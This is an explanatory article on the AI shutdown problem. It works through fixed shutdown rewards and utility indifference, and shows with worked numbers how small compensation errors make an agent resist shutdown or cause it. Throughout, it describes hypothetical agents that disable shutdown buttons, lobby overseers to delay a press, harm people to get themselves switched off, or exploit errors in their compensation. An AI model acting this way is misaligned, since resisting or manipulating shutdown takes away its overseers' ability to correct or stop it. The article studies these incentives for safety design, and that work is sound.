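# How small errors undo utility indifference and other designs for accepting shutdown

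## The shutdown problem and what it means for a solution to be exact

The shutdown problem is the problem of designing an artificial agent that does useful work and also lets people switch it off. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, splits it into three requirements: the agent shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, it does not try to prevent or cause the press, and it otherwise pursues its goals competently. The problem is part of the wider study of corrigibility, an agent's disposition to accept or assist correction by its developers, including shutdown, without resisting or manipulating them. Each requirement is easy to meet on its own. For example, a program that does nothing will never resist being shut down. Meeting all three in one agent has proved hard. Some of the best-known designs try to balance the agent's incentives so that it gains nothing by staying on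 or by shutting down, but a balance that works in theory may still fail if one of the numbers used to set it is slightly wrong.

Most of the theory treats the agent as a maximizer of expected utility. A utility function assigns a number, called a utility, to every possible outcome. The agent takes the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of the action's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The probabilities are the agent's own beliefs, which may be wrong. Saying that the agent "believes" or "wants" something need only mean that it acts as if it did.

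Suppose such an agent gets 10 for finishing a job and 0 if someone switches it off first. If it leaves the off button alone, it thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of being switched off, so it expects 0.7 × 10 = 7. If it spends some time disabling the button, it will finish the job a little late and get 9. It therefore disables the button, even though its utility function doesn't mention buttons or survival. Thornley quotes the AI researcher Stuart Russell on this point: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". An agent will act this way only if it knows that people can switch it off and has some way of interfering. Thornley's example of a system that meets neither condition is MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, whose goals therefore make no difference to whether it shuts down.

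Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, held that this reasoning covers almost any utility function, since an agent can nearly always score higher by continuing to run. *ShutdownMod* (2026), which presents a way of testing how AI models respond to shutdown requests, still gives the same reason for expecting the problem to be hard. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that an agent may have several goals, including respect for people's wishes, and that staying on may serve one goal without serving the whole set. A request to stop is also evidence that should make the agent think carrying on is more likely to end badly.

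Thorstad objects to using the shutdown problem to argue that AI could cause an existential catastrophe. The objection has force there, because an agent would have to care remarkably little about people to ignore an urgent warning of disaster. It is weaker against the arithmetic above, because a considerate agent still assigns a value to staying on and a value to shutting down, and there is no reason for the two to be equal unless someone has arranged it.

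If the inequality is reversed, so that shutdown is worth more to the agent than staying on, the agent has reason to get itself switched off. At best, it is useless because it shuts down as soon as it can. Soares and colleagues describe a worse case, in which an agent that cannot reach its own button might do deliberate harm so that its programmers press it.

Not everyone considers it a failure when an agent causes its own shutdown. Thorstad drops the requirement that an agent never do so, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe ought to encourage people to stop it. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, go further and defend building agents that want to shut down, on the grounds that such an agent will press its own off button if it has access to it. They regard the worry about manipulation as not so serious. Thorstad's exception, though, covers an agent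 that is about to do something terrible. It does not cover one that seeks shutdown when there is no danger, because its designers set the reward for shutting down slightly too high.

### The three-step model

Soares and colleagues reduced the situation to three steps. The agent takes a first action from a finite list, which may include tampering with the button or talking its programmers out of using it. The programmers then press the button or leave it, and the agent observes which. Finally the agent takes a second action, and shutting down is one of the possibilities. It plans backwards: for each first action and each observation it works out what it would do at the end, and then it picks the first action with the highest expected utility. For any first action that sum is

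expected utility = (1 − q) × N + q × S

Here q is the probability that someone presses the button given the agent's first action, N is the utility the agent expects if the button stays unpressed, and S is the utility it expects if someone presses it. Because the first action can change q, any difference between N and S gives the agent a motive to influence q.

N comes from the task utility, U_N, which is the programmers' first attempt at writing down their own goals. They include the button because they expect U_N to contain mistakes. S comes from the shutdown utility, U_S, which rewards shutting down. Soares and colleagues take U_S as given and admit that this is unrealistic. It isn't obvious what "shut down" should mean for an agent in the middle of constructing a building, which could stop its heavy machinery at once and endanger people nearby, or spend days taking everything apart first.

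The task is then to combine U_N and U_S into one utility function. Soares and colleagues set five desiderata for the result, which in plain words are these:

1. Once someone has pressed the button, the agent has reason to shut down.
2. It has no reason to stop people from pressing the button.
3. It has no reason to press the button itself, or to get anyone else to press it.
4. It has reason to build other agents, or new versions of itself, only in so far as they obey the button too.
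5. In every other respect it maximizes U_N.

The list covers the agent's reasons for acting, not how well the shutdown button is protected. Soares and colleagues think it is unwise to build a system that would resist shutdown if it could and then rely on it failing, because a system smarter than its makers may get past limits they thought were secure.

These demands differ in how much precision they need. Desideratum 1 matters only at the last step, after the button has been pressed. Any U_S that ranks shutting down above carrying on will satisfy it, and the designers can make the difference as large as they like. Desiderata 2 and 3 can conflict. If N is larger than S, the agent has a motive to lower the probability of a press, and if S is larger, it has a motive to raise it. When the agent loses nothing by tampering, only N = S satisfies both. Soares and colleagues point out, but do not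 resolve, a different kind of conflict between desiderata 4 and 5. An agent that puts effort into making every machine it builds obey the button is, to that extent, not maximizing U_N.

### Margin and knife-edge

The margin of a choice is the agent's expected utility for the wanted action minus its expected utility for the best alternative. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains agents by reward, has a closely related quantity called the action gap. Kolomeytsev (2026), in *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning*, defines it as the value of the best action minus that of the next best, so it is zero exactly when the two are tied.

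The margin between the wanted action and its nearest rival determines how much error a choice can tolerate. If the wanted action is worth 10 and its nearest rival 8, the margin is 2. An agent that misjudges each by less than 1 will value the wanted action above 9 and the rival below 9, so it will still choose correctly. When the margin is m, errors smaller than m/2 in the value of each option cannot change the choice. In *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning*, Farahmand proves an equivalent result for two actions. If the agent picks the wrong one and each of its estimates is off by at most ε, the true gap between them was at most 2ε. This is a worst-case guarantee, so a larger error may do no harm if it favours the wanted action or raises both options by similar amounts.

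Utility has no natural unit. Multiplying all of an agent's utilities by ten leaves its choices unchanged, so a margin of 2 is large or small only relative to errors on the same scale. This arbitrariness becomes a practical problem when designers combine U_N and U_S in one agent. As Soares and colleagues note, the size of the reward in U_S doesn't affect the preferences that U_S represents by itself, but it matters a great deal once the two functions are combined.

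When the margin is zero, there is no error small enough to be safe. A property that holds only when two quantities are exactly equal is a knife-edge property, and a simple case from Thornley shows how an agent with a shutdown button comes to stand on one. The agent has three options. It can leave the button alone, in which case the press probability is g. It can try to prevent the press, which lowers the probability to f, or try to cause it, which raises the probability to h. Tampering is free and does not affect N or S. Subtracting the expected utilities gives

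prevent − leave = (g − f) × (N − S)

cause − leave = (h − g) × (S − N)

Leaving the button alone is never the single best option. If N exceeds S by any amount, the agent prevents the press. If S exceeds N, it causes the press, and if they are equal, all three options tie. With f = 0.1, g = 0.3, N = 10 and S = 9.99, preventing the press is better by only 0.002, but the agent still prevents it. Even an exact tie is not quite what the designers want, because a rule of taking the best action does not choose among tied options. Mathematicians handle this by fixing a tie-breaking rule in advance, and for an agent with a shutdown button, somebody has to decide what that rule should be.

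Thornley proves the general result from six conditions on the agent's preferences and planning, without assuming that the agent maximizes expected utility. One condition is that the agent does not care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what happens afterward. Thorstad disputes this condition, arguing that an agent that respects people's wishes would mind disobeying a request to shut down. Thornley replies that it might be possible to train an aversion to tampering, but that nobody could be confident the aversion was general and strong enough to hold in all likely circumstances.

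Tampering also usually loses the agent some utility, if only by taking time. When N and S are close, this loss makes leaving the button alone the better choice, so the design can work over a range of values instead of at a single exact one. Soares and colleagues remark that a reward near the right value may be enough when manipulation loses the agent a lot, and that the reward has to be closer to that value as the loss shrinks. A more capable agent will presumably find ways to tamper that lose it less, so a design that tolerated a given error in one agent may not tolerate it in that agent's successor.

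An advantage of 0.002 is a small gain for the agent, but it is enough to make the agent disable the shutdown button. If the value of each option shifts by at most ε, the value of the best option also shifts by at most ε, so the agent's expected utility changes continuously. Its choice changes abruptly, because the agent leaves the button alone right up to the tie and disables it just past that point. Farahmand's result makes the same contrast reassuring for ordinary reinforcement learning, where picking the wrong action loses a negligible amount of reward if the gap between actions is negligible. In that setting, the agent's reward is what the engineers are trying to maximize. People want a shutdown button when they suspect that the agent's utility function is wrong, and then the agent's score on that function is a poor measure of what the button is worth to them.

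Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, built a small game in which a tiny gain for the agent can lead to a much larger loss for people. In CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, an agent tries to learn what a human values. Carey's agent has a 10 per cent chance of having a sign error in its reward function, and in half of those cases the error leads it towards an outcome worth −50 to people. The designers have set its reward for shutting down equal to what it would expect from carrying on once it reaches the point where people can press the shutdown button. The agent can also take a detour that avoids that point. If the detour slightly lowers its expected reward, it stays on the normal path, and people can give instructions that leave them better off on average. If the detour slightly raises its expected reward, it takes the detour, and people lose on average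 whatever instructions they give. Carey calls the design "brittle" for this reason. The figure of 50 is stipulated, so the game can't be used to estimate how often or how badly a real system would fail, but it does show that the size of the human loss need not depend on the size of the agent's gain.

### Where the errors come from

Errors get into these designs in three places. The first is the numbers the designer sets. Carey's flipped sign is an error of this kind, and the designer can also get wrong the reward for shutting down or the compensation in utility indifference, a design that makes up for the utility the agent loses when the button is pressed. *Human Control* (2023) describes this design as using a "carefully tuned compensatory reward". The right amount depends on how much task utility the agent expects, which designers may not know when they build the agent and which changes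 as it works. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that starts out indifferent to shutdown and then wins the lottery. Staying on is now worth more to it than the fixed reward for shutting down, so it has a motive to protect itself. Better judgement by the agent doesn't help, because an agent with flawless beliefs will act on the designer's mistake more reliably.

The agent can also misestimate how likely a button press is, what an outcome is worth, or what an action will bring about. Carey notes that a wrong prior (the agent's starting beliefs) can do the same damage as the wrong sign. Errors matter only if they shift one option relative to another, so an agent that overrates everything by 5 chooses as before. Learning tends to shrink these errors, though it need not if the starting beliefs rule out the truth. If the margin is positive, the errors may eventually fall below half of it and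 stop mattering, but if it is zero, they can keep shrinking without ever becoming harmless.

The remaining errors are in the agent's model of the human. Some designs, including the off-switch game, offer no reward for shutting down and rely on the agent believing that the person knows something it does not. Such an agent must estimate how reliable the person is. The agent in Carey's game assumes that the human gives the best instruction at least 99% of the time. If an agent's estimate is too low, it will override button presses it should have obeyed, and if the estimate is too high, it will shut down for accidental ones.

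## A fixed reward for shutting down

The simplest way to combine the task utility U_N with the shutdown utility U_S is to give the agent a constant reward, c, for shutting down. If nobody presses the button, U_N determines the agent's score. If somebody presses it, the agent scores c for shutting down and less than c for doing anything else. But any difference between c and the score the agent expects from finishing its task gives it a motive to influence whether somebody presses the button.

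### Too low and too high

Soares and colleagues proved one theorem about setting c too low and another about setting it too high. Both compare a default action, such as continuing the task, with an interfering action that earns less task utility but changes the probability of a press. In Theorem 1, interfering makes a press less likely, and the agent prefers to interfere whenever c is below some threshold. In Theorem 2, interfering makes a press more likely, and the agent prefers to interfere whenever c is above some threshold.

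Writing a penalty for resistance into U_N doesn't stop an agent from resisting if the shutdown reward c is low enough, because resisting still gives it more utility than shutting down. The theorem also covers behaviour that nobody would object to. Soares and colleagues mention an agent that takes extra care to make a machine it is building obey the shutdown button, which reassures the programmers and so makes a press less likely. The calculation is the same as for an agent that deceives them.

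If the reward c is too large and the agent cannot press its own shutdown button, it can earn c by behaving badly. The same worry applies to agents deliberately built to want shutdown. Conitzer (2026) proposes such a design in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* and warns that the system must not get itself shut down "by blowing up the world", or first release other powerful systems to make sure that it has succeeded.

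Carey shows a less dramatic failure in a version of the game with the sign error. The designers give the agent a large reward for shutting down, although shutdown is always worth nothing to people. The agent with the faulty reward function shuts down, as intended, but so does the agent with the correct one, so the game is worth exactly zero to the designers. If the agent has to obey a shutdown instruction and cannot bypass the button, their expected value is 0.9.

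### The range of safe values

The theorems state only that thresholds exist, but the proof of the first gives a formula, and the same steps give the second. Let v be the task utility the agent expects if it leaves the button alone and nobody presses it. Interfering costs k, so an agent that interferes and then finishes its task gets v − k. Let q be the press probability if the agent does not interfere, and p_low the probability after it has tried to prevent the press. Its two options are worth

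leave = (1 − q) × v + q × c

prevent = (1 − p_low) × (v − k) + p_low × c

The cost k appears only in the part where nobody presses. If somebody does press, the agent gets c however much work it has neglected. Writing d for the change in press probability, here q − p_low, and subtracting gives

prevent − leave = d × (v − c) − (1 − p_low) × k

The agent therefore resists when

c < v − (1 − p_low) × k / d

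For an agent that tries to cause the press, let p_high be the probability afterwards and let d be p_high − q. The same subtraction shows that it causes the press when

c > v + (1 − p_high) × k / d

Between these two values the agent leaves the button alone.

Suppose that finishing the task is worth 100, the penalty for interfering is 1, and the button has a 0.5 probability of being pressed, which the agent can change to 0.1 or 0.9 by interfering. The lower threshold is 100 − 0.9 × 1 / 0.4 = 97.75, and the upper one is 100 + 0.1 × 1 / 0.4 = 100.25. With c = 97, leaving the button alone is worth 98.5 and preventing the press is worth 98.8, so the agent prevents it. With c = 101, leaving the button alone is worth 100.5 and causing the press is worth 100.8, so the agent causes it. If only the penalty for interfering changes, the thresholds move as follows.

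| Cost of interfering, k | Safe values of c | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 77.5 to 102.5 | 25 |
| 1 | 97.75 to 100.25 | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 99.775 to 100.025 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 99.9775 to 100.0025 | 0.025 |
| 0 | 100 only | 0 |

The width of the range is proportional to k, and the range shrinks to the single point c = v when the agent loses nothing by interfering. Soares and colleagues say in a footnote that the reward must be more exact as manipulation gets easier, and this result quantifies their point.

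The range is lopsided. In the example, the designers can set c as much as 2.25 too low, but only 0.25 too high. This is because an agent that tries to prevent the press will probably finish its task, so losing k will probably lower its payoff, while an agent that causes the press will probably collect c, which k doesn't reduce. If the agent can press the button with certainty, p_high is 1 and the upper threshold is exactly v, however large k is, so the agent would wreck its entire task to collect a reward of 100.01.

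A reward of v is the only one that stays safe for every positive k, and Soares and colleagues choose it for their example. A reward slightly below v can leave more room for error. When interference can shift the press probability equally far in both directions, the middle of the safe range is v − k, which is 99 in the example and leaves 1.25 of room on each side. But if the agent finds an equally effective way of preventing the press with k below about 0.44, a reward of 99 is no longer safe, because the agent will use that method.

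*What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* proposes a stricter test: offer the agent chances to spend resources on causing or preventing the press, and see whether it refuses both. An agent with a fixed reward inside the safe range refuses when the offer requires a lot of resources. But unless c equals v, it will accept if the amount is small enough.

Whether the agent resists also depends on how likely it thinks a press is. Suppose that interference lowers the agent's utility by 1 and rules out a press completely, and that c is 90, which is 10 too low. If the agent thinks there is a 1 per cent chance of a press, preventing it gains only 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, so the agent does nothing. It starts to resist when it puts the chance above 10 per cent. An agent with a badly set reward can therefore pass every test its designers run while nobody has any reason to press the button, and then resist once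 somebody does.

### More capable agents

In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2019) simulated the effect of a fixed reward in a toy car factory. The agent runs the factory for 25 time steps and can build ten cars in each. Each petrol car earns it 2 until people press a button telling it to stop making petrol cars, and −2 after that. If the agent doesn't try to influence them, they press the button at the end of the sixth step. It can also build nine petrol cars in a step instead of ten and use the spare capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press. The button switches the agent to electric cars instead of turning it off, so the reward for an electric car after the press corresponds to c.

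Holtman tried seven values for that reward, half a point apart. The agent lobbied for a later press at 1.5 and an earlier one at 2.5. It didn't lobby at all when the reward was 2, the value of a petrol car before the press. At 0.5 it lobbied so hard that the press never came, and at 3 the press came after three steps instead of six. Since the agent gives up a car each time it lobbies, some values close to 2 must be safe too, but steps of half a point are too coarse to show how far the safe range extends. Holtman also points out that designers can't leave the choice of reward until the moment of the press, because the agent would then have a reason to lobby people about it.

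In another set of runs, Holtman kept the reward at 1 and varied how long each round of lobbying could delay the button press. This delay reflects the agent's intelligence, the loopholes in any rules against lobbying, and how well people and their institutions resist. An agent that could delay the press by a tenth of a step per round lobbied once and gained one extra step of petrol cars. Agents that could delay it by at least a step and a half per round put it off for the whole simulation. With a delay of five steps per round, the agent had to lobby in only about one of every five steps to do this.

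The thresholds above are for a single interfering action, but a real agent will have many, and c has to be safe against all of them. The action that loses the least reward for the change it brings about sets the limit on each side. Giving the agent more options can therefore narrow the safe range but never widen it. With c = 99, an agent will leave the button alone if its only way of stopping the press loses it 1 unit of reward. If a later version finds a software trick that does the same for a loss of 0.01, it will resist, even though nobody has changed its reward function.

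Capability can also increase v. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a study of how to govern AI systems that people may need to stop, describes Thornley's theorems as a tradeoff in which patience and the ability to discriminate among options make an agent useful but also strengthen its incentive to manipulate the button. A patient agent counts more future work towards v. If v rises from 100 to 10,000 while k stays at 1, the safe range is still 2.5 wide but now runs from 9,997.75 to 10,000.25, so the designers would have to get c right to within about 0.02 per cent.

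Perhaps k would rise too, because an agent whose time is worth more loses more by spending an hour on the button. If k and v grow in proportion, the percentage error that the design can tolerate stays the same. That seems a weak safeguard for an agent on a long project, for which an hour is a tiny fraction of the work.

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) has a related result for an agent that can switch off its supervisor. The agent earns one reward for serving its supervisor's requests and another for its own activities. It switches the supervisor off when the reward for serving falls below about 0.82 times the reward for its own activities. The paper concludes that the reward for serving would have to scale with the reward for the agent's own activities, which a fixed reward cannot do.

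### Raising the cost from outside

If the range is narrow because interfering takes few resources, designers can try to make it take more. Holtman suggests having a remote operations centre keep sending the agent signed permission to continue, with the agent treating a missing message as a press of the shutdown button. To disable this button, the agent would have to break the encryption or steal the centre's signing key, and either would use resources it could have put into its task.

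Such barriers widen the range, mostly on the side where c is too low. In the example with a press probability of 0.5, if c is 90 instead of 100, raising the cost of interfering above about 4.4 stops the agent from resisting. If c is 110, the cost has to be above 40 to stop the agent from causing the press, and if it can cause the press with certainty, no cost is enough. Making interference less effective widens the range more evenly on both sides. Raising k from 1 to 4 gives a range of 91 to 101, while keeping k at 1 and limiting the agent to moving the press probability by 0.1 instead of 0.4 gives 94 to 104.

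Barriers work much less well without a reward for shutting down. An agent with c = 0 would need to lose more than 44 of its 100 before it stopped resisting, and that threshold rises in proportion to v. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models this case as a confrontation with a finite cost and concludes that an agent that stands to lose all its future reward wants to avoid shutdown "at virtually any cost".

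Designers could also raise k by adding penalties for interference to the agent's utility function. Soares and colleagues distrust this, because the agent then has a reason to look for ways of influencing people that the definition of interference doesn't cover. Barriers outside the agent have a similar weakness, since k is how much the agent loses by taking the easiest route it can find, and the designers know only the routes they have thought of. *The Law of Stop* still prefers outside layers, in particular permissions that limit what a system can do before anyone needs to stop it, because these layers don't depend on the agent's cooperation.

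There is some experimental evidence on how large such an incentive has to be, though it comes from reward tampering. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained agents to unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid world. The agents also earned reward for relieving certain internal needs, and could tamper by using an extra action that reset those needs directly. With no penalty for this action, only 1 of 20 agents learned the task. Metoyer calculated that in a simplified version of the task, an ideal agent would stop tampering once the penalty exceeded 0.0114 per use. With a penalty of 0.01, 3 of the 20 agents learned the task. With a penalty of 0.1, all of them did, although 7 still tampered at least once per attempt.

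The ideal agent would have finished the task even with no barrier to tampering, since tampering was worth only about 0.012 to it. The trained agents did far worse than that small advantage would suggest. If the same holds for shutdown, a barrier just high enough for a perfect planner may be too low for a system that learned by trial and error.

The cost of interfering, k, can be negative. Carey notes that an agent might gain slightly by dismantling the shutdown button and using its physical or computational resources for something else. With k = −1, c must be at least 102.25 to stop the agent from preventing the press and at most 99.75 to stop it from causing one, so no constant satisfies both conditions.

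Even a good barrier doesn't stop v from changing. With c = 100 and k = 1, the agent begins to resist shutdown if v rises by more than 2.25, and tries to bring about its own shutdown if v falls by more than 0.25. A change in v can help if a request to stop makes the agent less optimistic about carrying on, as Thorstad says it should. If the request lowers v from 100 to 85, an agent with c = 90 will want to comply. That works only if the agent draws the right conclusion from the request, and it doesn't solve the problem of ordinary gains and losses in v. Holtman credits the researcher Stuart Armstrong with a way around this, in which the agent itself calculates the right reward when someone presses the button.

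## Utility indifference when the compensation is slightly wrong

A shutdown reward fixed in advance becomes wrong when the agent's prospects change, as when the agent wins the lottery. Utility indifference replaces the fixed reward with a formula. The agent calculates how much it expects to lose if the shutdown button is pressed, and the compensation is set to match, so it rises and falls with the agent's prospects.

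### From a detonator to a general formula

*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) describes an AI whose motives nobody fully understands and a person ready to detonate explosives that will destroy it at the first sign of defection. An AI that means to defect will first disable the person or the explosives. Armstrong proposes changing the AI's goals only where they concern one event, X, such as a quantum measurement with two possible results. If the result is 1, the explosives almost certainly go off.

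The construction groups together possible worlds that share the same history up to X. Within each group, it adjusts the utility of every world where X is 1 by subtracting the average utility of those worlds and adding the average utility of the worlds where X is 0. If those averages are 20 and 90, every world with X = 1 gains 70. Those worlds keep the same ranking among themselves, but the average is now 90 for both values of X. Armstrong proves that an AI with the new utility function makes the same decisions before X whatever the probability that X will be 1. The designers need to be able to change the utility function but don't need to understand it.

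Making the AI believe that X will never be 1 would have the same effect on its behaviour. The forum post *AI indifference through utility manipulation* warns against this, because a very capable AI could deduce that people had influenced its beliefs and might act to change them back.

*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) applied indifference to agents that learn their values from people and so have a motive to manipulate what they learn. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) extended the compensation to a switch from any reward function to any other at a set time. Just after the switch, the agent receives the reward it would have expected under the old function minus the reward it expects under the new one. The paper proves that the agent pursues the old function as well as it can until the switch, and the new one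 afterwards.

### Why the press probability drops out

Soares and colleagues put the idea into their three-step model. If nobody presses the button, the agent scores U_N. If somebody presses it, the agent scores U_S plus a compensation that depends on its first action, a:

f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed; a] − E[U_S | pressed; a]

The first term, written v_N(a), is the task utility the agent expects after action a if nobody presses the button. The second, v_S(a), is the shutdown utility it expects if somebody does.

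After a press, the agent acts exactly as it would if it were maximizing U_S alone (Theorem 3). By the time of the final action, a is in the past, so f adds the same amount to every remaining option. If shutting down scores 1, carrying on scores 0 and f is 99, the two options are worth 100 and 99, and the agent still shuts down. The definition is therefore not circular, even though v_S(a) depends on what the agent will do after a press, and the agent's utility function contains f.

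The agent's expected utility for a first action is then easy to work out. If nobody presses, it expects v_N(a). If somebody presses, it expects

v_S(a) + f(a) = v_S(a) + v_N(a) − v_S(a) = v_N(a)

The two cases are worth the same. With q(a) for the press probability after action a, the total is

(1 − q(a)) × v_N(a) + q(a) × v_N(a) = v_N(a)

and q(a) has dropped out. Theorem 4 follows directly: of any two first actions, the agent prefers the one with the higher v_N, however small the difference. It will not give up any task utility to make a press more or less likely. Theorem 5 restates this by comparing agents. Before it sees the button, the agent chooses exactly as a U_N-maximizer would if it were sure that nobody was going to press. Some faults remain even when f is exact, such as having no reason to keep its own shutdown mechanism working.

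### Adding an error

Now let the compensation be f(a) + e(a), where e(a) is the error. A press is then worth v_N(a) + e(a) to the agent, and its expected utility becomes

(1 − q(a)) × v_N(a) + q(a) × (v_N(a) + e(a)) = v_N(a) + q(a) × e(a)

The agent's expected utility again includes the press probability, multiplied by the error e. If e is negative, the agent gains by resisting a press, and if e is positive, it gains by causing one. With e = −5, a press probability of 0.5 lowers expected utility by 2.5 and a probability of 0.1 lowers it by 0.5, so cutting the probability from 0.5 to 0.1 gains the agent 2 units. With e = +5, raising the probability from 0.5 to 0.9 gains it the same amount.

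Whether the agent acts on this depends on k, the task utility it loses by interfering. If interference shifts the press probability by d and the compensation error e is the same for every action, the agent leaves the button alone as long as e is between −k/d and +k/d. With k = 1 and d = 0.4, the compensation can be 2.5 too low or 2.5 too high. In the same example, a fixed reward could be 2.25 too low but only 0.25 too high. The formula tolerates larger errors because its compensation depends on the action. An agent that loses 1 unit of task utility by interfering also gets 1 unit less in compensation, so it can't recover the loss by being switched off.

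A fixed reward c is a special case of the formula, with an error of c − v_N(a), which changes whenever the agent's prospects do. Letting the agent calculate its own compensation removes that source of error, but the tolerance is still k/d, which shrinks to zero as interfering gets easier. The tolerance is also an absolute amount. In the example, compensation that is 1 per cent too low is safe on a task worth 100, where e = −1, but not on a task worth 10,000, where e = −100.

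### Errors that cancel

The error that matters is the gap between the compensation and what the agent itself expects to lose. Suppose shutting down is worth 0 by itself, and an agent believes its task will earn 100 when it will actually earn 60. If the agent calculates its compensation from the same false belief, it expects 100 whether or not anyone presses the button. It is then exactly indifferent to the press, though it may do the task badly.

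If well-informed engineers supply the correct figure of 60 instead, the agent expects to lose 40 by being switched off, so it resists, which makes the more accurate number less safe. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore specify that all the calculations should use the agent's model of the world where it differs from the true one. Carey similarly describes the principle as giving the agent what it would expect "on its own estimation".

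The table continues this example with four sources for the compensation. As before, k = 1 and d = 0.4, so errors up to 2.5 are harmless.

| Source of the compensation | Amount | Error, e | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The beliefs it plans with | 100 | 0 | Leaves the button alone |
| The designers' correct estimate | 60 | −40 | Prevents the press |
| Its own estimate from last week | 95 | −5 | Prevents the press |
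| A separate learned predictor | 103 | +3 | Causes the press |

A stale estimate causes the same problem as the lottery, on a shorter timescale. If the agent's expected task utility rises by 1 a day and the compensation is updated once a week, the error passes 2.5 on the third day, and the agent resists shutdown from then until the next update.

The last row describes a common arrangement in reinforcement learning, in which an actor chooses actions and a critic predicts how much reward will follow. If the critic supplies the compensation while the actor relies on some other estimate, e is the difference between the two estimates. Two estimates that are each within 1 of the truth can differ by up to 2, so improving both shrinks the error. But the error may never reach zero, as it must if the agent loses nothing by interfering.

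A mistaken belief about the press probability is harmless when e is zero, because the agent's expected utility then doesn't depend on that probability. When e is not zero, the mistake can make a tolerable compensation error dangerous. An agent with e = −2 and k = 1 leaves the button alone if it thinks it can lower the press probability by 0.4, because it expects to gain only 0.8, which is less than k. If it wrongly thinks it can lower the probability by 0.6, it expects to gain 1.2 and tries.

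### Errors the agent can look for

So far the error has been the same for every action. When it varies, the agent compares v_N(a) + q(a) × e(a) across all its available actions, which favours those whose compensation is too high. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with mean zero and a standard deviation (typical size) of 2. The agent has several ways of causing a press with probability 0.9, each of which reduces its task utility by 1 unit, and their errors are independent. Assume that the compensation for leaving the button alone is exact.

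With ten methods, the best has an error of about +3.1 on average. After the loss of 1 unit, using it is worth about 1.8 more than leaving the button alone. With a hundred methods the advantage is about 3.5, and with a thousand it is about 4.8. The advantage grows because the agent has more estimates to choose from, even though the estimates are as accurate as before.

Armstrong suggested that people check the construction by taking a cruder version of the utility function that they understand and confirming that the averages for X = 1 and X = 0 match across large groups of worlds. This check would catch a compensation that is too low everywhere, but it would miss errors that cancel out within a group, which an agent can exploit by picking the action with the most favourable error.

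Holtman simulated an agent with this kind of error in the toy factory where it can lobby for an earlier or later press. One version of the compensation went back to the step just before the press and replayed the agent's last action. If that action was lobbying, the agent also made nine petrol cars in that step, worth 2 each under the task reward and −2 each under the reward that applies after the press. The subtraction turned this difference into an unintended bonus of 36. Because the agent values rewards more the sooner they arrive, an earlier press made the bonus worth more. When one round of lobbying could move the press by a full step, the agent lobbied twice, and the press came after four steps instead of six. When one round could move it by five steps, the agent lobbied once, and the press came after the first step. When one round could move it by only 0.2 or 0.5 of a step, the agent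 didn't lobby, because the bonus was worth less than the cars it would lose.

An agent may also be able to create an error in its compensation. Holtman's main design calculates what an agent with only the shutdown reward would earn after the button press, and subtracts that amount from the compensation. In some simulated worlds, the agent built a device that would detect such an agent and sabotage its production. No such agent existed, so the device never went off, but it lowered the calculated amount and so raised the compensation. The agent then lobbied for an earlier press to collect the larger compensation.

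Holtman first proposed shielding the agent's computer so well that building a detector would lose the agent more than the tiny amount it could gain. But an agent that misunderstands physics might build a detector that could never work and count the gain anyway. False beliefs normally cancel, but here they don't, because the agent believes different things about the real world and the imagined one that sets its compensation. Holtman's second remedy redefines the calculation so that the real and imagined agents look identical from outside, which leaves a detector nothing to detect.

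### Compensation at every step

In the three-step model, the agent needs one compensation for each first action. Soares and colleagues note that an agent that acts and observes many times needs one for every partial history, meaning every sequence of actions and observations that could precede a press. With ten possible actions and two possible observations per step, there are 3.2 million such histories after five steps, so a practical agent has to estimate the compensations instead of storing them.

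Recalculating the compensation as the agent goes along creates another problem. *Utility indifference*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, describes an early version in which the compensation is a single adjustable offset. If each later version of the agent uses a new offset, the present agent disapproves of what its later versions will value and has a reason to interfere with them. If the agent allows for all the future offsets from the start, it goes back to ignoring what happens after the shutdown button is pressed.

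Holtman's design calculates the compensation once, when the shutdown button is pressed. The agent receives what it would earn from then on with only the task reward, minus what it would earn with only the shutdown reward. Its total from then on equals what it would have earned without a press, so at any earlier step it values futures with and without a press equally. Working backward through the steps, Holtman proves that before the press the agent acts exactly as it would with the task reward alone, and that after the press it acts exactly as it would with the shutdown reward alone. In the simplest simulations, where the agent could only build cars, lobby or do nothing, it never lobbied, even when one round of lobbying could move the press by five steps.

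The proof requires the agent to keep its reward function intact. In the basic version, it also requires the world to respond in the same way whichever reward function the agent is running. The agent's picture of the world doesn't have to be correct. Holtman extends the result to learning agents that replace the true probabilities with estimates, provided the estimates are internally consistent. This applies the earlier point about shared beliefs to a many-step setting.

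The simulated agent, however, plans by working through every possible future exactly, which no practical system could do in a complicated world. Suppose an agent plans ten steps ahead and expects 20 a step, while a faster routine that looks only five steps ahead calculates its compensation. The agent expects 200 from carrying on and 100 from a press, so e is −100, even though both calculations use the same beliefs. Holtman's theorem doesn't cover this case. Applying it to approximate planning would require a limit on how far the two estimates can differ, and interfering would have to reduce the agent's expected utility by more than that difference.

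The formula of Soares and colleagues also fails when the agent is certain that somebody will press the button. It uses the task utility expected if nobody presses, and calculating this then means dividing zero by zero. Armstrong had warned about this in 2010 and recommended a quantum measurement partly to avoid it. The problem arose in Holtman's simulations, where the agent could often predict with certainty that the press would come at the next step. When Holtman had the simulator substitute zero for the undefined value, the agent lobbied to delay the press. Holtman's own formula avoids the division by starting from the press and calculating what would follow under each reward.

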